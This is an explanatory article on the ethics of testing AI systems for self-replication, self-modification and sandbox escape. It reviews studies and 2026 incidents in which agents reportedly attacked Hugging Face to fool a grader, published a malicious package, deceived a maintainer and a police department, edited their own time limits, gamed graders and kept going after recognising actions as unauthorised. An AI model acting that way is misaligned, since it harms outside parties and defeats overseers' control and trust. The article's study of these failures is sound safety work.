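# Ethics and safety norms for research that tests whether AI systems can self-improve or escape containment

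## What these experiments are and why they pose an ethical problem

AI safety research on self-improvement and escape tests whether an AI system can do things that nobody would want it to do unsupervised, such as copying itself to another computer, rewriting the program it runs in, helping to build a stronger successor or getting out of the environment that holds it. AI companies run these experiments on their own models, and government institutes, universities and nonprofit testing groups run them too. Much of the work consists of capability tests, which measure what a model can do, including harmful things, rather than how it usually behaves. These tests pose an ethical problem because they have to give a dangerous ability a chance to appear. If it appears somewhere the testers did not foresee, it may harm people who never agreed to take part.

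A model's ability to cause harm does not always match its tendency to misbehave. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gives the example of a model that is dangerous because it obediently helps a malicious user. Another model may break rules while trying to be helpful and do no damage. The worst cases involve a highly capable system that pursues something its operators did not intend.

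### From language model to agent

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, together with software that uses them to continue a piece of text. On its own it only produces text, so a computer command it writes does nothing until somebody runs it. In the early days of chatbots, people did that by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people at the company, which makes the Claude models, used to generate short snippets of code and copy them into a text editor.

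An agent makes the copying unnecessary. Engineers wrap the model in a second program, often called a scaffold, which gives it a task and a set of tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next command. This loop can repeat thousands of times. Because an error message from one command becomes input for the next, an agent can often correct its own mistakes with nobody watching. Agents at Anthropic now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

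An agent that can run commands can also do damage with them, so testers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox is typically a software imitation of a computer, with its own files and little or no connection to anything else. It is one part of containment, which covers all the measures that keep a tested system from affecting anything outside the test. Containment also includes monitoring and a person with the authority to switch the system off.

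Test environments vary in how isolated they are, and testers sometimes loosen the isolation on purpose. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access in a test of hacking ability because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents used that access against real targets in a small number of runs.

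A released product usually refuses to help with hacking, partly because the developer trained the model to refuse and partly because filters screen its inputs and outputs. In a test with reduced safeguards, the testers switch such protections off. The sandbox stays closed, but preventing harm now depends entirely on the sandbox and whoever is monitoring it.

### Five kinds of experiment

Tests of self-replication measure whether an AI system can set up a working copy of itself on another machine. Besides copying its weights, the system needs a computer powerful enough to run the model, the right software and a way to start the copy. Testers can study these steps one at a time, or use a harmless stand-in for the weights.

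In experiments on self-modification, researchers let an AI system change its own code, tools or instructions, then measure whether the changed version performs better. The underlying model usually stays the same while the scaffold around it improves. Recursive self-improvement goes much further, with an AI system building a better AI system, which builds a better one in turn. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in mid-2026 that no system could yet do this. Developers therefore test components of the process. With each release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026.

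In an escape test, researchers ask a model to get out of its sandbox. Escape and self-replication can each happen without the other. An agent that starts a copy of itself on a second machine inside the sandbox has replicated without escaping. Getting a single unauthorised message onto the open internet counts as escape, even if the agent hasn't copied itself. A tested system can also take out-of-scope actions, meaning actions the researchers did not authorise, without escaping. For example, an agent with permission to browse the web might use that access to attack a stranger's website.

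Researchers also train models to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior. For example, they might train a model to deceive its users or pursue a concealed goal, then see whether their detection methods find the fault. Such models are often called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. This work creates something harmful that did not exist before, whereas a test of self-replication or escape measures an existing model. It therefore resembles gain-of-function research, the biology experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities, including ones that could make a pathogen more dangerous. The comparison also partly fits self-modification if the modified system ends up more capable than the original, but it fits a plain capability test less well.

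Hacking tests are a fifth kind. Testers build target computers with security flaws and measure whether the model can find and use them to gain access. They usually do this to learn how much the model would help a criminal or a defender. These tests belong here because an agent could use the same skills to leave a sandbox or take over a machine to run a copy of itself. A hacking test can also lead to an unplanned escape. According to CSIS, models in one of OpenAI's hacking tests left their isolated environment in July 2026 and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

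### Three risks in one example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Juniper and hires a small institute to test whether Juniper can replicate itself. The institute's staff put Juniper in a sandbox with a second, empty machine, switch off the filters and give it two days to get a copy of itself running on that machine.

One risk comes from the model itself. If Juniper can copy itself, it has that ability whether or not anyone tests for it. After release, a criminal could instruct it to spread across hijacked computers, or Juniper might copy itself while working as an agent on an ordinary job, to finish sooner. The institute did not create this risk, and if it cancelled the test, the risk would be just as large but no one would know about it.

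Running the test can itself cause harm. Suppose the sandbox has an unnoticed flaw. Juniper fails to get the empty machine working and, on the second night, starts its copy on a dental clinic's server, which causes the clinic to lose a week of appointments. Juniper could do this without any wish for freedom, since it was carrying out the task it had been given. But the clinic would not have been harmed without the test. It is an outside party, an organisation that the test affects without having agreed to take part, and it had no say in whether the knowledge was worth the risk.

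Suppose the sandbox holds, Juniper succeeds on the empty machine and the institute has to decide what to publish. Its log contains every command that worked. Anyone with a similar model could use the log to skip two days of trial and error, and the text might end up in the training data of later models. Announcing only that Juniper can replicate would reveal much less, but it would still tell other people that the attempt is worth making. A risk like this, which arises from the spread of true information, is called an information hazard. Publishing nothing also has a drawback, because the companies that rent out servers cannot prepare for something they have never heard of.

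The three risks need different remedies. A stronger sandbox protects the clinic but doesn't reduce the risk from the log. Locking the log away reduces that risk but leaves the clinic unprotected, and it may lead three other institutes to repeat the experiment, each with its own chance of an accident. Two people who disagree over whether the Juniper test was safe may have different risks in mind.

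### Why testers remove protections

If the institute had left the filters on, Juniper might have refused the task in its first reply. The staff would have learned that the filters work against a direct request, but not whether Juniper can replicate. That matters because the filters might one day fail. Users find wordings that get past them, thieves may steal a model's weights, and anyone can train the refusals away if a developer publishes the weights. Testers therefore have to study the model without its protections to find out how much harm it could do.

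For the same reason a reassuring result is worth only as much as the effort behind it. Suppose that before the test the staff think it equally likely that Juniper can and cannot replicate. Let *d* be the probability that their test reveals the ability if Juniper has it, and assume that the test never reports an ability that is absent. If the test finds nothing, the probability that Juniper can replicate after all is

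(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*).

A half-hearted test might have a *d* of 0.2. A negative result then lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%, which is hardly worth the trouble. With a *d* of 0.95, the same result lowers it to below 5%.

Raising *d* takes skill and money. CSIS notes that a model's performance varies substantially with its prompts, tools, scaffold and available time, and with the user's expertise. An agent may fail because the testers wrote poor instructions or stopped it after an hour. Repeating the test helps if the agent failed by chance, but very little if it lacked a necessary tool, because then it will fail every time.

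Most of what raises *d* also makes an accident worse. More time, better tools, a live internet connection and no refusals give Juniper a fairer test, but also more ways to reach the clinic. CSIS holds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce the real settings in which harm would occur, and that after the recent containment failures, testers should not try to make them do so. If that is right, even a good test will leave some doubt, and testers have to decide how much danger to accept to reduce that doubt.

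### Why the question became practical

When AI agents lost track of their work after a few minutes, a poorly secured escape test was unlikely to hurt anyone. That has changed as agents have become able to complete longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tracks this by calculating time horizons for new models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the time a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

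In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of November 20, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The newer figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the increase is clear. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person. A model has an even chance of success on tasks of that length, which would be a poor record for an employee but a good one for an agent trying to leave a sandbox, since the agent can often try again and a single success may be enough.

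The figure of 27 hours applies to tasks with checkable answers, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Even so, the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. This weakness hinders recursive self-improvement, where somebody has to choose which research to pursue, more than it hinders replication or escape, because it is very easy to check whether a copy is running.

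AI systems already do a good deal of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. The estimate is tentative because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, Claude also collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and worked fully autonomously on none of it. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Anthropic screens each of their actions before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 in total.

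Measuring how much all this speeds up progress is harder. METR examined the question inside Anthropic that autumn. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

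## Experiments on self-replication, self-modifying code and escape

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help (Pan, Dai and colleagues, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They used two models with publicly downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model a scaffold for running commands and told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the same computer. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was working at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

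The researchers needed downloadable models because an agent built on a company's hosted model cannot copy the weights. It can copy only the scaffold, and the copy stops working as soon as the company cuts off access.

The "red line" in the title comes from international statements on AI safety, which list self-replication among a few abilities that AI systems should never have. The task was fairly easy because each agent started in a folder that held its weights, program code and launch scripts. The agent had to work out which scripts to run and clear obstacles along the way, and some agents still failed. To resolve a possible conflict between two programs, one agent shut down the program running its own model, which ended its trial.

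Pan and colleagues also report that an agent avoided shutdown by replicating, but they had added code to catch the shutdown signal and instruct the agent to replicate first. Because the agent was following an instruction, the test shows that it could replicate before being shut down but gives no evidence that it wanted to survive.

The Fudan group's larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 models ten times each on a somewhat harder task. The agent had to copy itself into a second container, a light kind of sandbox that shares its host computer's operating system. It received the address and login details, and had to obtain the container from a local imitation of a cloud provider's login service, transfer its files and install the necessary software, some of which the researchers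 had deliberately left off the list. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once, although parts of the paper give the number as nine. The best succeeded in seven of ten trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, consists of 20 separate evaluations of skills that a replicating agent would need, such as passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing power, obtaining model weights and keeping a copy running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of them over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on new computers and staying there. The institute considered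 them unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

A review of the field, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the 2025 Fudan study as weakly plausible evidence that current systems can replicate autonomously and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. The conflict is smaller than these ratings suggest, because a model could easily pass the Fudan test and fail RepliBench. The Fudan agents were given a machine and a login, while RepliBench measured, among other things, whether a model could obtain these itself.

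### Whether copying to a prepared machine counts

System administrators copy folders to other machines, install missing packages and start services every day. A sceptic may say that an experiment in which an agent does the same only confirms that the agent can program.

Pan and colleagues anticipate this objection in their 2025 paper by defining a replica as a copy that runs, can do everything the original can, keeps going if the original stops, and can replicate again. These requirements exclude a file that somebody has copied and a weaker model that an agent has installed. The definition is a good reason to call the result a replica, but it doesn't show that making one was difficult, and on that point the sceptic is mostly right. In the 2024 experiment, the machine, the files and the launch scripts were all in place. The 2025 version also required the system to log in and install some missing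 software, which is still routine work.

An easy task can still be dangerous. The Fudan researchers point out that people increasingly give agents access to other devices, such as servers they help manage. Such an agent would be given a prepared machine as part of its job. The objection does hold against concluding from these results that a population of AI systems could spread on its own, because that would require using machines without their owners' consent.

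An experiment from May 2026 comes closer to that situation. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), working with Palisade Research, gave the agent a target computer but no login. The agent had to find a security flaw, use it to take control of the computer and install a working model on it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 16 of 48 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, against two of 36 for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed a Qwen model instead, so by the Fudan definition they did not replicate themselves.

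These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to about 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for Qwen, whose weights are public, but less so for GPT-5.4, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI.

Air and colleagues then tested whether an agent could copy itself along a chain of servers. They rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, put a different security flaw on each of the last three, and gave a single instruction to a Qwen agent on the first. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, the agent took over the second server and started a copy of itself, which took over the third and started another, which did the same on the fourth. Settings on each machine directed the agent to the next rented server. The researchers ended the run there, with the last copy still able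 to attack. They do not mention in their description of the run whether the three companies that rented out the servers knew what would happen on them.

A sceptic can object that the targets were prepared, each with one easy flaw and no defences. In remarks repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected a much less frightening outcome in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* likewise saw the results more as a preview of future hacking tools than as a rogue AI breaking loose. Hardware is also a practical obstacle, because the smallest model that succeeded ran on a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, which few hijacked computers have.

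For the best models, copying themselves and breaking into badly secured machines are no longer the hard parts of self-replication. None of these experiments has shown an agent taking over suitable hardware that its owner is defending and then staying on it. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

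### Whether agents replicate without being told to

All the agents described so far had instructions to replicate. The 2025 Fudan paper includes one trial without such instructions, in which an agent read that a new version would replace it and copied itself to another machine. But the agent also had instructions to try to keep the system running, which is close to telling it to replicate.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, studied the tendency more systematically. They put 21 models, one at a time, in charge of an online service on a cluster of computers and ran each one ten times in two situations. In one, the service was overloaded and the agent had to restore it, which it could legitimately do by starting more copies of itself. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting copies down and the agent had to keep the service available. They measured the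 overuse rate, the share of trials in which the agent started more copies than the task required.

In the overload test, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial. Qwen overused in all ten trials and Claude in none, which is good evidence that a model's tendency to replicate can differ from its ability to do so. Under the shutdown threat, Claude overused in nine trials and Qwen in none, so a ranking of models by their tendency to replicate would depend heavily on the situation.

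Some of the paper's other conclusions are less well supported. When the researchers forbade the use of cluster resources, OpenAI's o4-mini replicated in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they also told the model it would be replaced if it failed, the number rose to three. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the threat overriding the rule, but one extra trial could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models obeyed the ban completely, but in their results Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in all ten trials.

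They conclude that more than half of the agents show a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Both statements may be true, because "replicate" has a different meaning in each. In the cluster, an agent could replicate by asking the management software to run more instances, and for hosted models such as Claude no weights moved. An agent that starts six copies where three would do is wasteful and might crowd out other services on a real cluster, but this is very different from setting up an independent copy on a stranger's machine.

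### Programs that rewrite their own code

With self-modification, the worry from the start was that a program able to edit its own code might also edit the limits on it. In 2023 researchers at Stanford and Microsoft published the Self-Taught Optimizer, a program that uses a language model to improve other programs and then improves itself the same way, while the language model stays fixed. Because the generated code could in principle get around the sandbox, the researchers counted how often it did. With GPT-4, this happened in fewer than 1% of cases.

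The best-known early case comes from the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024 to run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. In one run, it edited its code so that the program kept launching itself. In another, its experiments took too long, and it tried to extend the time limit instead of making them faster. The limit was part of code that the system was free to edit, and changing it was the shortest way to finish. That is enough to explain the attempt, although people sometimes describe it as a machine resisting control.

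In 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, rewrote a coding agent's scaffold over many generations and raised the agent's score on a test of fixing real software from 20% to 50%. Its developers ran it in a sandbox with human oversight. In a side experiment on making the agent report its work truthfully, one version got a perfect score by interfering with the check instead of fixing the problem.

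In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026), an independent researcher, names the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine as forerunners and tries to stop the system's agents from changing its limits. Agents may rewrite the system's prompts, tools, notes and procedures, but not the grading programs, the hidden test data, the budget or the rules for accepting changes. The system accepts a new version only if scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fall by no more than 0.03 and costs rise by no more than half. If scores jump by more than 0.3, the change waits for a person to review it, presumably because so large a gain is more likely to be a grading error than a breakthrough. Each agent that works on a problem also has a spending cap, normally four dollars.

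In October 2026 Ganesan applied the system to fourteen problems for about $180 and obtained four results in quantum information that went beyond the published state of the art. Self-modification seems to have contributed little to these results. When the system tried to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, its fixed part rejected the change as too expensive. Ganesan also writes that manual changes were decisive for several results.

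The paper is more informative about the controls. Agents exploited lenient grading four times, usually within a single round, even though they could not alter the grading programs. Fixed grading evidently prevents tampering, but agents can still find and exploit leniency in the grading. In three further runs, Ganesan removed human approval. An agent chose the problem and wrote the program to grade the answers, and other agents audited its work. One audit correctly rejected a task that relied on an outdated record. In one run, however, the score's direction was reversed, and none of the automatic checks detected the error. The mistake did little harm in a search for mathematical objects, but the same checks would be a weak safeguard for a system whose changes could do damage.

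### Leaving the sandbox

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the University of Oxford and AISI, introduced the first benchmark for escape from containers, which many developers use to hold agents. It has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. They told the agent that it was in a container and should get out, but not which weakness they had planted. To succeed, the agent had to read a secret text stored just outside the container. The container ran inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine.

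Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of attempts and GPT-5 in 50%. Both did well at exploiting common configuration mistakes but never solved the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, fewer than the older GPT-5, and the researchers suspect a side effect of training. Unwillingness may be part of the reason, since GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early.

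Two months later, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with forty times the budget. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. Its 14 failed attempts all failed because the agent crashed its own sandbox. In some of the crashes across the newer models, the outer virtual machine also stopped responding. The researchers counted crashes as failures, not escapes, because a crash would attract attention. However, the crashes show that long runs can damage the equipment meant to contain the agent.

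The models also found four unplanned ways out, which the researchers then closed. This is worrying because the test's designers were focused entirely on escape and still missed them. However, the benchmark measures how well models exploit weaknesses left in place, so its scores do not estimate how often an agent would escape a carefully maintained sandbox.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report of test results published with the model in April 2026, describes how the model escaped its sandbox when instructed to, without any planted weaknesses. Air and colleagues cite the episode as proof that a leading model can discover and exploit real vulnerabilities and get out on its own. They add that the model did not copy its weights, so the escape did not involve self-replication.

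### What readers can check about the precautions

The table compares the precautions that six papers mention when describing their methods. "No mention" means only that this description leaves out the precaution. The laboratory may still have taken it.

| Study | Isolation | Network access | Human approval during runs | Outside review beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Two ordinary machines at first, then an "isolated" one with unspecified extra security | Local network at first; no mention of the internet | None | No mention |
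| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Containers on one server; forced stop after 40 minutes or two hours | Local imitation of a cloud login; no mention of the internet | None | No mention |
| Zhang and colleagues | "Secure, isolated" containers in a commercial cloud | Connection to outside providers for hosted models | No mention | No mention |
| Air and colleagues | Containers on a private network, then rented servers | Public addresses on the rented servers | None; software approved every command | No mention |
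| Marchand and colleagues | Container inside a virtual machine | Internet on | No mention | No mention |
| Ganesan | Fresh sandbox and spending cap for each problem-solving agent | Off in local sandboxes; on for some agents in autonomous runs | For unusually large gains; none in autonomous runs | No mention |

These experiments measure what an agent can do alone, and having a person approve each command would change the result. The lack of human approval during a run is therefore less alarming than it looks. Approval before the run would not affect the result, but none of the six descriptions mentions an outsider who gave it.

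Readers can check a precaution best when it is part of the software. Marchand and colleagues released their tasks together with the program that creates the outer virtual machine, so another laboratory can build the same double enclosure and try to break it. Air and colleagues released their set-up, their instructions to the agents and the records of the runs. The same files would also help somebody repeat the attack, and the Oxford and AISI team kept a set of tasks private.

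Precautions specific to one room or network are much harder to check. Nobody outside Fudan can tell what the "additional security measures" of 2024 were. The stronger protection also came too late. By Pan and colleagues' own account, they moved to the more secure machine because they had already seen an agent copy itself between two networked computers, which the stronger protection should have guarded against.

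Researchers use the word "isolated" especially loosely. Zhang and colleagues apply it to an environment in which some agents depended on a connection to an outside company. Air and colleagues describe an isolated network between their containers, yet report that some agents, most often Claude Opus 4.6, downloaded model weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested the download, which did no harm but shows that those agents could reach the internet. Readers know this only because the researchers happened to describe the behaviour. An outsider would need a record of outgoing connections to confirm that a test was closed, and none of the six methods descriptions includes one.

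## When tests reached people and companies outside the laboratory

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents under test attacked or deceived people and companies that had no part in the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular, a firm that AI companies hire to test their models for security risks, all had such incidents. Almost all happened in hacking tests. None happened in a test of self-improvement or self-replication, and no tester had asked an agent to escape. These incidents are still the best available evidence of how capability tests fail, because escape and replication tests are set up in much the same way. They give a capable agent a hard task, plenty of time and reduced safeguards, and rely on a sandbox to contain it.

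Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a target computer and bring back a piece of secret text, called the flag, as proof that it got in.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a security flaw that the agent must use to capture the flag. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public can use.

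Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents all got their software packages from the same internal service and noticed one another through it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Flaws in the shared service also let agents reach the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

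According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes behind Hugging Face's dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of Hugging Face's computers. They also used an account at a second company to store stolen credentials and took over a customer's application running at a third. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face has since led to a lawsuit and European inquiries.

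Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could fool it. Early press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grader would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. OpenAI concludes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

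Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, which they had not intended. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some used riskier methods the longer they reasoned.

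The agents could tell that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "This is arguably unauthorized," but added that it still needed a solution. Another stopped because it did not want to harm real infrastructure, and a different agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. Their reasoning suggests they thought the cheating research would be useful to everyone and were generally inclined to help their peers.

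OpenAI uses automatic systems in its products to review what agents do. The company believes these systems would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but they were not running during the test. Software that monitored the network for ordinary security problems was running, and it raised several alarms before the attack.

### A wrong setting in Irregular's tests

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three, all in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between it and Irregular.

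In one exercise, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online and broke into it. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. OpenAI reported on August 4 that one of its models had attacked a real website in an Irregular exercise after the same kind of confusion over a name (OpenAI, 2026).

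In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository most people use to install Python software. To open an account there, it tried to find money for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

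In the third case, an unreleased research model could not reach its simulated target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The models needed little skill to get in, because they used weak passwords and pages that anyone could open. Such runs were also rare. Anthropic found six among the 141,006 it searched, so someone who read a thousand of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular adds in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the trouble usually began hundreds of steps into a run, and that the firm often has only two or three days to complete thousands of runs. Ordinary security software helps little, because in a hacking test it also flags everything the model is supposed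 to do.

Irregular traces the disclosures to a single scenario, the one with the unlucky name, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three cases. If Anthropic is right, a better name would have prevented only one case, while closing the connection would have prevented all three.

### Access that the testers had granted

AISI ran its hacking test with reduced safeguards and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Between July 25 and July 28, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It counted 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*.

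In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent people messages and files intended for them or their AI coding tools to run. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

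Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because most of the actions stemmed from one agent's sustained effort, and agents that continue another agent's work are not independent trials. Sol's run was also connected to another company's agent, because it reused a login token that agent had discarded.

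On October 9 Anthropic disclosed an incident from a much more ordinary test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip through the site's form. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police were still angry, and the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases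 "involve real victims, grieving families".

Anthropic's October report also covers models that exploited flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that its owners sold. The company switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. OpenAI and AISI have also tightened their rules.

### How the causes compare

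| Incident | How agents reached outsiders | Could they do the task as intended? | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Broke out through flaws in a shared service | Often not | Most carried on, knowing that the attack was out of scope |
| Anthropic models in Irregular's tests | Connection left open by mistake | Not always; some could not reach the simulated target | Two models carried on and one stopped |
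| OpenAI model in Irregular's tests | Connection left open by mistake | Not stated | Seems to have taken the site for part of the exercise |
| AISI | Internet access granted on purpose | Yes, but some faulty prompts suggested otherwise | Unclear |
| Philadelphia police | Live websites were part of the test | Yes | Not stated |

Only OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox. In every other case, the agents used a connection that was already open, and closing it would have kept them from reaching outsiders. OpenAI had closed the connection, but its agents still got out because they could all reach one service that was connected to the internet.

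Tasks with no honest solution contributed to several incidents. Such tasks seem to make misconduct more likely, but they seem neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to finish properly. At OpenAI, if the tasks were spread evenly, thousands of agents must have had one that no model had ever solved, but only about 1,200 agents appeared on the message board.

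Better instructions would have helped in some cases. AISI had not told its agents what they could use the internet for because it thought models trained to behave well did not need to be told. Anthropic suspects that its models might not have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But OpenAI's agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw or fail the task, and they responded by looking for ways to make a forbidden solution seem legitimate.

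### Careless testers or misaligned models

In July Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up for its incidents, calling them closer to a "harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Its prompts had given Claude false information, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so these details did not prove that a target was real. Capture-the-flag exercises also require the model to attack something. Anthropic took some comfort that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself, while Opus 4.7, the oldest, had carried on after recognising a real system.

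In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It now thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The new assessment found two faults in the models: biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue) and recklessness (a willingness to keep trying even when this could do harm).

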